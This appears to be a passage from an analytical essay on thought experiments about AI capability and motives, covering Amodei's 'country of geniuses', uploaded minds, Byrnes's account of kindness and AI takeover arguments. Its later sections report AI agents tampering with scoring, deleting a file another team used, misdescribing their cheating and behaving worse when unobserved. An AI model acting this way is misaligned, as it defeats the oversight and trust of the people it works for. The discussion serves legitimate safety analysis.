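50 million × 200 = 10 billion

At ten times human speed, the country's 50 million geniuses do as much thinking as 500 million people, and at 200 times they do more than everyone alive. Amdahl's law could reconcile the two figures, because a mind that thinks 200 times as fast gets only ten times as much done if about 90 per cent of its work speeds up. But Amodei is comparing cognitive actions, which shouldn't have to wait for anything outside the mind, so the ten may just be a cautious round number. If the 50 million stands for a million copies at 50 times human speed, as in the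 AI 2027 forecast, giving the country a further time advantage would count speed twice.

The story also depends on the country's sudden arrival. Suppose the same 50 million turned up over several years as employees of a few well-known companies, whose offices the adviser could inspect. The adviser would still have reason to worry, but would have many more options than if the country had appeared overnight. Real AI is arriving more like the employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) himself argues that the size of the risk depends on choices by AI's builders and by the societies that govern them, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster.

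### Do the five limits protect anyone?

The limits of 2024 slow down a country of geniuses that is trying to cure diseases more than one that is trying to cause harm.

The outside world slows down work with living cells, but a cyberattack happens in software, where the attacker often learns within seconds whether a step has worked. Building a fleet of robots would still take factories and time. Missing data and chaos would hamper any plan to run the world, since nobody can foresee how a war or a political crisis will develop, but causing damage takes less foresight. An attack only has to succeed once, while it takes years of trials to establish that a medicine helps patients without harming them.

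Amodei's fourth limit, constraints from humans, assumes that the AI is aligned. He wrote that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or hurt people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". Legal requirements for clinical trials wouldn't stop an AI that ignores the law or obeys a terrorist. People could still resist such an AI by force or cut off its power, but this limit was mostly about law-abiding behaviour, which would be missing when it was most needed.

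Institutions are still slow, and this now works against the defenders. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses in that time. In 2024, slow institutions mainly delayed the benefits. By June 2026, he worried that they would delay protection, and he asked for binding rules that would let a government block the release of an unsafe model, much as it can ground an aircraft.

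Two of Amodei's estimates from September 2026 show how differently the limits affect good and bad outcomes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The disaster could come about ten times as soon as the cures. This ratio is rough because it compares a forecast of an achievement with a fear about what might become possible, but its direction fits the argument about the limits. He proposes that AI companies slow the improvement of their models, which would be a deliberate constraint from humans.

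For economic disruption, the limits work much as they did in 2024. If hospitals and law firms adopt AI slowly, their patients and clients wait longer for the benefits, and their staff keep their jobs longer.

### Too small a country

Some readers think Amodei's picture is too conservative. In the LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one asked why AI should stay just above the level of the best humans for 5 to 10 years, with about a million copies, when it could become radically smarter and far more numerous. This reader doubted that anyone could be sure the bottlenecks are unavoidable, since AI might put more intellectual work into a problem than our whole civilisation has put into any topic. Another thought that humanlike robots alone would speed up physical experiments at least tenfold.

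The first reader went much further than Amodei. If AI beats top experts in 2027 and people go as fast as possible, the reader expects energy production to grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁰ by 2035, which means doubling every three months for eight years. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, so production would be more than a million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and most of the equipment would have to be in space. This isn't impossible, but the argument for it assumes that almost every limit on Amodei's list is overcome at once.

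Amodei says in a footnote that it is good for his predictions to be tame, because the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb. An Anthropic employee defended him by suggesting that humanity probably doesn't want things to change much faster. The employee gave odds of 30 to 40 per cent that technologies such as advanced nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes would arrive within the essay's 5 to 10 years, if powerful AI did. A critic replied that holding back something so valuable, with such obvious military uses, would take unprecedented international coordination.

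The complaint that the image assumes a fixed level of ability looks stronger after Amodei's later essay. In January 2026 he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help. A country of geniuses that could do that would soon surpass genius, so the image probably understates what would follow. This doesn't weaken the warning, which depends only on the lower level of ability. But the essay on benefits describes a world where AI stays near that level, which implies that somebody has decided to slow down.

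### Laws, habits and institutions

Other critics think Amodei expects too much. In the Marginal Revolution post *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, the economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of the 2024 essay. But he considered human imperfections and existing institutions and laws "more binding" than Amodei does, so he expected slower progress. The post is a few lines long and gives no estimate.

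Amdahl's law shows that a small disagreement about how much work can be sped up is enough to separate Amodei's forecast from Cowen's. For work that must happen in sequence, a tenfold speedup is possible only if at most a tenth of the work stays at its old pace. If Cowen thinks approvals, committees and reluctant customers make up a fifth of it, the limit falls to fivefold. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* praises the essay but asks what America, or any country, would have to do to get the benefits on Amodei's schedule.

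In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They link to Amodei's essay as an example of "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles. This isn't quite fair, because Amodei lists human constraints as one of his five limits and calls the idea of an instant Singularity false.

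The two sides are closer on medicine than the label suggests. Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who say AI will soon cure nearly everything and people who think slow clinical trials settle the matter. They want to know whether drug testing can become faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change. Amodei also suggests improving the trial system, and even setting up new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. He expects AI to help bring this about, whereas Kapoor and colleagues see it as a job for people that could easily go badly or not happen.

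Experience supports their view on timing. They point out that many people resist self-driving cars even though these are safer than human drivers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in fields where mistakes can kill, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Some of that caution is justified. They describe a sepsis-prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

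The past is a weaker guide if the AI is as good as Amodei supposes. Hospitals would have less reason to distrust a tool that worked than they had to distrust one that missed most of its cases. Rivalry between countries could also speed up adoption, because patients would travel to a country that approved real cures years before its neighbours.

### Skills that need practice

A different problem with the sepsis tool was that its makers could not tell how good it was until doctors tried it on patients. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) builds a general argument on this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he denies that a datacenter of geniuses with little contact with the economy would then quickly become able to cure Alzheimer's or manage a large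 company.

Reed's argument starts from the claim that getting good at most things takes practice. AI models are good at programming because the internet is full of actual programs, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. No comparable archive records each step and its result when people negotiate with a militia or raise money for a start-up, so models have no examples to learn from, however much they could learn from each one. Reed compares training on descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

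Reed doubts that an AI could get the practice it needs from simulation, for two reasons. First, an AI that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is any good. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. Second, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, Reed argues that customers reveal their preferences only by choosing, so the information about whether they want a product doesn't exist until somebody offers it to them. He adds that he prepares for weeks to play *Twilight Imperium*, a twelve-hour board game, and his plans collapse within about five minutes.

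This is a real disanalogy. Listeners asked to imagine 50 million geniuses picture people with decades of practice at dealing with other people, because every genius they have heard of had such practice. An AI model could know more than all of those geniuses and still have no experience managing anything.

Reed's isolated datacenter is more like Branwen's time chamber, which also cut its occupants off from the world, than Amodei's country. Amodei's geniuses can practise because they use the internet, direct experiments and give instructions to people. If a million copies each work for one day and their developers can combine what the copies learn, the model gains more than 2,700 years of experience in a day. This would provide plenty of quick feedback, but adding copies would not speed up feedback that takes years, such as whether a company's strategy paid off.

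Reed concludes that superintelligence will spread from field to field as companies put AI to work in each one, though he warns that his claims are bombastic and that he would like them to be true. If he is right, the dangers on Amodei's list would also arrive at different times. An AI can practise breaking into computers endlessly and get instant feedback, but neither is possible with ruling a conquered population. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this pattern, as they were much better at breaking in than at judging what they were up against.

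### Geniuses at the office

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested how well six current models do the ordinary work of Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a manager would have sent back the work on every task.

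The models made some mistakes that an experienced researcher would be unlikely to make. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as an important finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement.

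In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by humans. But two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. If the two rounds are comparable, the best Claude model's score rose 17 points in about three weeks.

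"None on any task" understates what the models can do, because Epoch drops tasks once the models can do them and keeps the ones they still fail. It removed a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and it now partly automates that step. A Nobel laureate in chemistry might not meet Epoch's standard for graphic design either. But Amodei's definition is stricter than a Nobel Prize, because it requires the AI to outdo the most capable humans at everything they can do through a computer. These models don't meet that definition. Amodei wrote in his first essay that such AI could arrive "as early as 2026", and less than a month of that year remains.

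Yet AI systems already meet parts of Amodei's definition. They have proved famous unsolved theorems, which was his first example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls the model "jagged AGI", meaning general intelligence with very uneven abilities.

Whether work is checkable or open-ended doesn't fully explain the unevenness. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering, where models can practise easily and a computer can check much of the work. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a milder form of the same weakness. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but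 not on software engineering*, gives it a record score of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. A model's strengths seem to depend on what its company chooses to train it on, as well as on which skills are easy to practise.

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on work with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. That is evidence against treating the mathematical proofs as a sign that AI will soon reach genius in everything else.

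People in a real country have different weaknesses, so someone can usually do what the others can't. A population of 50 million includes many thousands of people who could design a clear chart. Fifty million copies of Fable 5.1 would all tend to make the same cluttered chart, and would have to learn to make a better one or give the job to someone else.

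## Would an uploaded person be safe? Human motives and AI motives

If Amodei's country of geniuses consisted of uploaded people, the security adviser would have a better idea of what its citizens wanted. An upload starts with the memories, loyalties and scruples of a particular person, whom others may have known for decades. Some people who fear AI built from scratch would therefore rather see uploads, or people with enhanced intelligence, reach superhuman ability first. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would kill us all. Yet they seem to favour enhancing human intelligence, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu point out in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025).

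Suppose a company uploads a trusted AI safety researcher, runs her at 365 times normal speed, and asks her to work out how to build an AI that won't turn against people. Her motives may matter more than her speed, because no tool can check a plan for making AI safe the way Lean can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that wrong plans must convince some people, since experts disagree with each other so much. An AI that only wanted to please its makers would look for a plan that convinced them. The researcher wants a plan that works, because her friends and family will have to live with the result, so she has a reason to report its weak points.

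Byrnes also gives a more general reason to want human-like minds. If people can bring about a good future, then a sufficiently human-like AI probably can too, and if people can't, the future will go badly whatever we build. This is a reason to think that human motives can be good enough, but it doesn't show whether they would stay good enough in one person who runs on a computer for centuries.

### Centuries of drift

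Human social instincts have always worked in people with human bodies, in a human culture and at human speed. The uploaded researcher grew up under those conditions but has now lost most of them. A reply that arrives the next day feels to her like it took a year, and people tend to become erratic without social contact. The company could upload some friends to join her, but the values of a closed group can also drift without any of its members noticing.

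An uploaded person's values might change even if she stayed sane. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes argues that people find it normal, and often good, for their goals to change over the years. A machine that wants only to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting that until cancer is cured. People lack this kind of reason to keep their values, because what they want to want depends largely on what would impress their friends and idols. An upload's values could therefore be less stable than a ruthless AI's.

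Being able to edit her own mind would make this worse. People often want things they wish they didn't want, and an upload could remove those desires. She might delete her need for rest, then her boredom, and then the loneliness that makes her want to talk to anyone outside. Each change could seem sensible to her at the time.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what speed does to the risk. Let *r* be the chance, in each subjective year, that her values change in a way the people who uploaded her would seriously regret. The chance that this has not happened after *n* subjective years is

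P = (1 − r)ⁿ

| Time outside | Subjective time | P if r is 0.1 per cent | P if r is 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7 years | 99 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 1 month | 30 years | 97 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 1 year | 365 years | 69 per cent | 3 per cent |

Nobody knows the yearly risk *r*, and it probably wouldn't stay constant, since some people become steadier with age. But a yearly risk that we accept in our colleagues could become almost a certainty for an uploaded person within one calendar year.

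The company could limit the drift by restarting from the original scan. Each copy would work for one subjective year, write up her findings and end, much like the short-lived workers in Hanson's em economy. But after fifty rounds, a new copy would have only one year to read fifty years of notes. An earlier copy who had changed her mind could also persuade later copies through her notes, if she argued well. And the researcher might not agree to this, since every copy would end.

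### Power and getting caught

Byrnes discusses what power does to people as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, and says he went back and forth on it for a long time. The pessimist thinks much of human honesty depends on the chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being found out and feeling ashamed. A far more capable mind could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, and then nothing would hold it back. The uploaded researcher would have some of this ability, with six hours to prepare for every minute of conversation.

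The optimist answers that people also take pride in being honest when no one could find out. Some care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, whom they could gain nothing by deceiving. The optimist also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee is only one example, though, and he still had to deal with colleagues and foreign officials who thought as fast as he did.

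Speed could also weaken the researcher's sympathy for the people outside. Byrnes thinks people recognise their own kind partly through innate responses to faces, ways of walking, speech and touch. To a mind running 365 times as fast as ours, a one-second smile would seem to last six minutes, and a spoken sentence would be drawn out and too low to hear. The people outside would look as they do in Critch's film. She could slow down to talk to them, but only if she wanted to.

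Several uploads could monitor one another, and uploads of different people would do this better than copies of one person. Amodei similarly argues that a balance of power works among humans partly because they vary enormously, but that AI models may all fail in the same way because companies train them with similar methods.

One clear disadvantage of uploads compared with AI is that people object strongly to being switched off or altered against their will. Developers can at least try to train an AI that refuses immoral orders but doesn't resist when they shut it down or retrain it.

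One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues was certain that a single superintelligent human would bring a high risk of disaster, because that person would have preferences, probably selfish ones, that the rest of us don't share. This seems right if the person has no equals and nobody can stop her. Human values make an upload easier to predict at the start, but they don't justify giving anyone unlimited power. Brain emulation is also so far behind AI that nobody can choose it yet. For now, the example of an uploaded person is mainly useful for thinking about how much an AI's motives would have to resemble ours.

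### Von Neumann in the box

A listener to Yudkowsky's interview with Lex Fridman objected that his story of a person in a box among slow aliens assumes, without showing, that an AI and humans would be alien to each other. In the listener's version, the mathematician John von Neumann is in the box and the slow beings outside are humans. The listener thought that even an army of von Neumanns wouldn't try to kill everyone, however much they disapproved of something like factory farming, because they would see the people outside as being like themselves.

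Von Neumann is an awkward choice, since he reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, but readers can substitute a gentler genius without changing the point. The speedup is the same in both versions, so our judgement depends on whether the mind in the box feels kinship with those outside. Kinship is clearly relevant, so Hofstadter's test counts against neither version. But each story starts from its own assumption about whether an AI would feel kinship with us.

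The listener argued that AI would resemble humans because it learns from human writing, and the data matter more than the method of learning. For example, different methods of finding the highest point of a function tend to find the same point. Another reader replied that these methods often stop at the peak nearest to where they started. Similarly, two very different minds might be equally good at predicting human text.

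Yudkowsky had replied in the interview that human text is a mere shadow of what people are like inside, and that training a system to predict it need not produce a human mind. A novelist can write convincing dialogue for a murderer without wanting to kill anybody, and an AI might imitate kind people without being kind. This is a good answer to the view that human data guarantee human motives. It doesn't show that an AI's motives will be alien, since one way to predict kind people is to work somewhat as they do.

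### Where kindness comes from

Byrnes instead asks what makes people kind. In his account, the brain has built-in reward signals that make eating when hungry feel good and pain feel bad. Some of these signals are social. With what he calls "Sympathy Reward", a friend's pleasure feels good and a friend's distress feels bad. "Approval Reward" works the same way when the friend is thinking about you. If your friend Zoe is watching you and seems pleased, you feel good, so you want her to like what you do. The effect spreads to times when Zoe is absent and you only imagine her reaction, so people end up taking pride in following rules even when nobody is watching.

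Sympathy alone would not be enough to make a powerful AI safe, because an AI that wanted only for people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. Approval Reward adds some respect for what people want, which Byrnes thinks human decency depends on.

An ordinary reward would not have the same effect on a machine. Byrnes expects that if a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot is seen following the rules, the robot will learn to want people to *notice* it following rules, which is different from caring about them. His explanation of human kindness, which involves a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, is still a hypothesis, and he says nobody has worked out all the details.

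If Byrnes is right, the safety of an upload depends on which parts of the brain it includes. The cortex does most of the learning and reasoning, so a company in a hurry might emulate it well and the hypothalamus badly. The upload might then keep the person's knowledge and polite habits for a while, with nothing to renew their concern for other people. A complete upload would keep that concern, but it would also include the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. Byrnes would leave those drives out of an AI, which is one advantage of building a mind from scratch.

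His warning is mainly about "brain-like" AI, a future kind that would learn roughly as the human cortex does. It would have no Approval Reward unless programmers added one, and they don't yet know how. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he expects that such an AI would not be even slightly nice without some conceptual breakthrough.

Byrnes is much less sure about language models. They show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people, because they learned to imitate people. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes says he can't tell who is right, and the answer matters little to his argument, because he argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will never reach superintelligence. That assumption looks weaker than it did when he wrote in 2025. He gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem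 that might stay unsolved despite great rewards, and a language model has since proved it. However, the ability he said AI lacked was founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year without human help. If language models do reach superintelligence, his argument doesn't settle what their motives would be.

### Characters learned from text

Amodei, whose company makes AI models, thinks human writing gives them human-like motives. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that models pick up a vast range of "personas" from pre-training, the stage in which they learn from huge amounts of text. Later training, he says, mostly selects among these personas rather than creating a new goal from nothing. He uses this to argue against the claim that AI must end up pursuing one narrow goal at any cost.

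His best evidence is an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. After cheating, Claude decided that it must be a "bad person" and began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers instead asked Claude to cheat whenever it could, because that would help them understand the environments, the other misbehaviour stopped. Cheating was possible in both versions, so the difference seems to come from what cheating implied about Claude's character.

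A machine that cared only about its score should not be much affected by what cheating implies about its character. The result fits the idea of personas well and resembles the role of self-image in Byrnes's account of people. But it doesn't show that Claude feels anything like shame. Human writing has many characters who do one bad thing and then many more, and a system that has learned this pattern may continue it.

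Amodei himself stresses that a human-like character isn't necessarily reassuring. Models are trained on many stories in which AI rebels. A model might also take a moral idea to extremes and conclude that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. He compares this to raising children. Most people who learn not to hurt others follow the rule, but a fraction do terrible harm because of their brains, experiences or circumstances. An AI that went wrong in the same way would be far more powerful than any of these people.

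### Human vices or alien drives?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues in detail that an AI's motives would be alien. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training gives an AI strange preferences that only happen to produce good behaviour while it is weak. They compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having children but produced people who love ice cream. In an online appendix, they list behaviour by real models that they say fits this theory, such as blackmail in a test scenario, regular cheating on coding tasks, flattery, and praise for Hitler from the chatbot Grok.

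Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply that everything on the list is distinctly human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter each other, and Hitler was a person. They also reject the comparison with evolution. Evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly. They think training is closer to how a person learns. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

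Barnett and colleagues are right that these examples don't favour alien drives over human ones. But their own "human drives" theory is also hard to refute, because people have done so many kinds of bad things that almost any misbehaviour has a human precedent. A system that imitates people will also misbehave in human-looking ways, whatever is going on inside it. Cases with no human precedent are more telling. In transcripts that OpenAI has published, a model considering whether to cheat keeps repeating phrases like "they parted illusions", which sound like nothing a person would think. Certain strange strings of text can also make a model drop its usual restraint. Barnett and colleagues dismiss such inputs on the grounds that future AI won't normally face inputs chosen to make it fail. That may be optimistic, since attackers already look for them.

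The essay's main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence and make no predictions testable on present systems. Some readers replied that a logical argument about future AI is still an argument, and that dangerous behaviour may not appear until models are much more capable. Both replies are reasonable, but if weak models provide no evidence about strong ones, pessimists can't cite present misbehaviour as evidence for their view either.

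One can also accept that an AI would have alien motives but deny that this would lead to disaster. Image-recognition programs are alien in that tiny changes to a picture of a gorilla can make them label it a school bus, but they classify ordinary pictures well. Strange motives would lead to catastrophe only if they affected what the AI did in situations that matter, and did so by making it seize power. The book's argument is strongest for an AI that can reshape the whole world, because even a small flaw in its values might then be fatal. The example of the uploaded researcher suggests that we shouldn't trust a human with that much power either.

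### How often models cheat

New evidence on how far human writing determines behaviour appeared in December 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach the goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

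| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 per cent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 per cent |

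The small differences may not mean much, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, according to Faisal. But the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and all these models learned from enormous amounts of human writing. If that writing were enough to determine a model's behaviour, the rates should be much closer together. Even among Google's models, the rates range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. The rest of the training, and perhaps the model's ability, must make a large difference.

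Models differ widely in how often they cheat, but this doesn't settle what an AI is like. The spread is compatible with both Yudkowsky's view and Amodei's, since it could come from different alien minds or from different human characters. People who have read the same books also differ a lot in how often they cheat. A low rate could mean that a model cares about doing the job properly, that its developer trained it specifically against this kind of cheating, or that it can tell when it is being tested.

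The rate also depends largely on the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with different warnings. Strict rules and a threat of automatic failure cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more after a warning. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the systems that ran the test. Some of the models may have understood the rules and looked for another way to get the same result.

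Models' answers about their cheating are no more reassuring. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts only behaviour that broke an explicit rule or went beyond the permitted scope, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The answers don't show whether the motive was human-like or alien, because people who break a rule they accept usually know they have done wrong but also make excuses.

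Byrnes's distinction between caring about a rule and wanting to be seen to follow it suggests a better test: observing what a model does when it believes nobody is watching. Anthropic's researchers have tried something like this by directly altering a test model's beliefs so that it thought no one was evaluating it, and Amodei reports that it then behaved worse. That behavior is closer to that of the robot with the reward button than to that of a person with firm principles, though many people also behave worse in private. An uploaded researcher could face the same kind of test, because her owners could repeatedly restart a saved copy of her and stage a different temptation each time. As an expert on AI safety, she would probably guess what they were doing, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in some of its tests.

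## What the cases share and when they mislead

All eight cases start from people, and each keeps something fixed so that the listener can reason from something familiar. In seven of them, the listener judges what minds could do with more speed, more copies or more ability, while in the case of the uploaded researcher, the listener mainly has to judge what a mind would want. The last column of the table compares each case with AI as of late 2026, except where it mentions the future.

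| Case | What is amplified | What stays fixed | Intended conclusion | Difference that matters most | Effect on the estimate of what AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-motion film | Speed | Quality of thought | To fast AI, humans would be like plants | Measured speedups run from tens to thousands, far below ten million | Overstates |
| "That Alien Message" | Speed and average intelligence | Human character | Minds inside a computer could outwit the people who run it | AI developers have built earlier systems and can monitor new ones | Overstates AI's freedom to act, understates what it knows about us |
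| Time chamber and emulated brain | Speed | One person's skills | A fast mind is very useful once it can communicate | Cells and human reviewers stay slow | Overstates for laboratory work, about right for mathematics |
| Ems and the Duplicator | Number, and speed for ems | Each worker's full set of skills | The economy could double in months | Current AI can do only parts of many jobs | Overstates now, may understate later |
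| Planet of remote workers | Number | Human-level skill | AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent | AI systems may not share an aim | Overstates unless they do |
| Slow, normal and automated companies | Speed, number and typical quality | Total compute | Automated AI research could go about 20 times as fast | Researchers may run short of experiments | Overstates if they do |
| Country of geniuses | Quality, speed and number | Ability a little above the best humans | AI could bring huge benefits and be a huge security threat | Models lack the practice that human geniuses have had | Overstates now, understates if AI improves itself |
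| Uploaded person | Speed and power | Human motives | Human values would make a powerful mind safer | AI gets its motives from training | Little bearing on ability |

In several cases, the minds have ability at or near a human level. These cases overstate what AI can do now, since current models fall short of that level in some kinds of work. They may also understate what AI could do later, since future models may go well past it. Speakers who call such a case conservative are usually thinking of future AI, while critics who call it inflated are thinking of present AI, so both can be right.

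### One difference can cut both ways

An "all the more so" argument works only if AI matches the imagined people in every ability they would rely on. Current AI doesn't, because its skills are so uneven. A model has proved the Riemann hypothesis, yet no model has met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on any task Epoch tested. A plan can fail because the AI lacks one skill it depends on, however good the AI is at everything else.

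Having many copies doesn't help with a missing skill. Suppose a plan needs a rare skill that one expert in a thousand has. Among 10,000 different experts, the chance that at least one has it is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

Among 10,000 copies of one randomly chosen expert, the chance that any has the skill is only 0.001, because either all of them have it or none does. Greenblatt and Lifland recognise that their automated company has this problem. They write that even if each AI researcher were as good as the best human, the group could do worse than a human group because its members' ideas are less varied. Their estimate assumes that somebody has solved this problem.

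But copying also makes a missing skill easy to supply. Once developers have trained one copy to do something, they can give the skill to all 10,000, whereas a human expert would have to teach 9,999 colleagues. Copies also share the computation used in training. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine that training their AI researchers takes about 10²⁸ operations. A human brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁴ in a lifetime, so the AI needs at least 10,000 times as much computation as a person. Divided among 200,000 copies, though, the training takes 5 × 10²² operations each, which is less than a person needs.

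Companies can also make money by filling the gaps. In a footnote to *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Branwen responds to the argument that nobody will have a reason to use a general AI because specialised tools will always beat it. Suppose a person spends one hour directing tools that take nine hours to do the rest of a job. If the tools become 100 times as fast, the job takes 1.09 hours, and the person's hour is 92 per cent of the total. A company would then gain a great deal by replacing the person with a faster general AI, even if every tool still beats that AI at its own task.

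Developers can also alter an AI. They can train away its weaknesses, which adds to its abilities, but they can also try to train away any wish to escape, which may make it easier to control. The prisoner in Vinge's house would be much less of a threat if the masters could edit the prisoner's wishes. But if AI systems trained one another, they could spread an aim that their developers never intended.

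AI mostly has the advantage over ems when it comes to merging what separate copies have learned. Hanson assumes that ems' minds can't be merged, so two ems who have studied different subjects can share what they know only by talking. Developers may be able to combine what many copies of a model have learned, so someone reasoning from his ems would underestimate what AI could do in this respect.

### Ability, takeoff and trust

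Many misunderstandings arise when a speaker makes a good case for one claim and the listener comes away believing another.

Cases about speed and number are about what AIs could do, and they leave open what AIs would want to do. The case of the three companies is about takeoff. AutomatedCorp's researchers do the work the company gives them, so a listener who accepts the 20-fold speedup learns how soon more powerful AI might arrive, but not whether it would obey anyone. Karnofsky's argument about takeover relies on a population of remote workers and needs no takeoff, so someone who expects AI research to go only twice as fast can still accept it.

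Uploads bear on whether a mind can be trusted and controlled, but the answer may depend on how powerful that mind is. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses the fear that training gives AI strange, inhuman drives that become catastrophic as the AI grows more powerful. The essay takes this fear seriously but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AI of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. An imagined upload can show what might go wrong with human motives, but not how capable an AI must be before slightly alien motives become dangerous.

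Amodei uses his "country of geniuses" to discuss all these topics, and he separates them carefully in his essay. People who hear only the phrase miss those distinctions.

Anyone who argues that AI will soon take over has to show that progress will be fast, that AI will be able to take over, and that it will be willing to. If the claims are independent, a listener who gives each one a 70 per cent chance should give all three together about 34 per cent. Hearing three vivid stories in a row tends to make the listener more confident instead.

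### Steinhardt's three anchors

In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) argues that imagined cases should play a part in predicting AI, because past trends miss too much. AI systems have repeatedly gained new kinds of ability just by becoming larger, and extending existing trends would not have predicted these abilities. *More is different for AI*, the introduction to the same series, describes an "Engineering" camp, which reasons from existing systems, and a "Philosophy" camp, which reasons about very advanced ones. Steinhardt started out mostly in the Engineering camp, and came to think that its own evidence is a reason to take thought experiments seriously.

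Steinhardt suggests predicting future AI from three reference points, or anchors: current AI systems, humans, and a perfect optimiser, which always does whatever best achieves its objective. The perfect optimiser is the source of Bostrom's example of an AI that is asked to make paperclips and turns the planet into paperclip factories.

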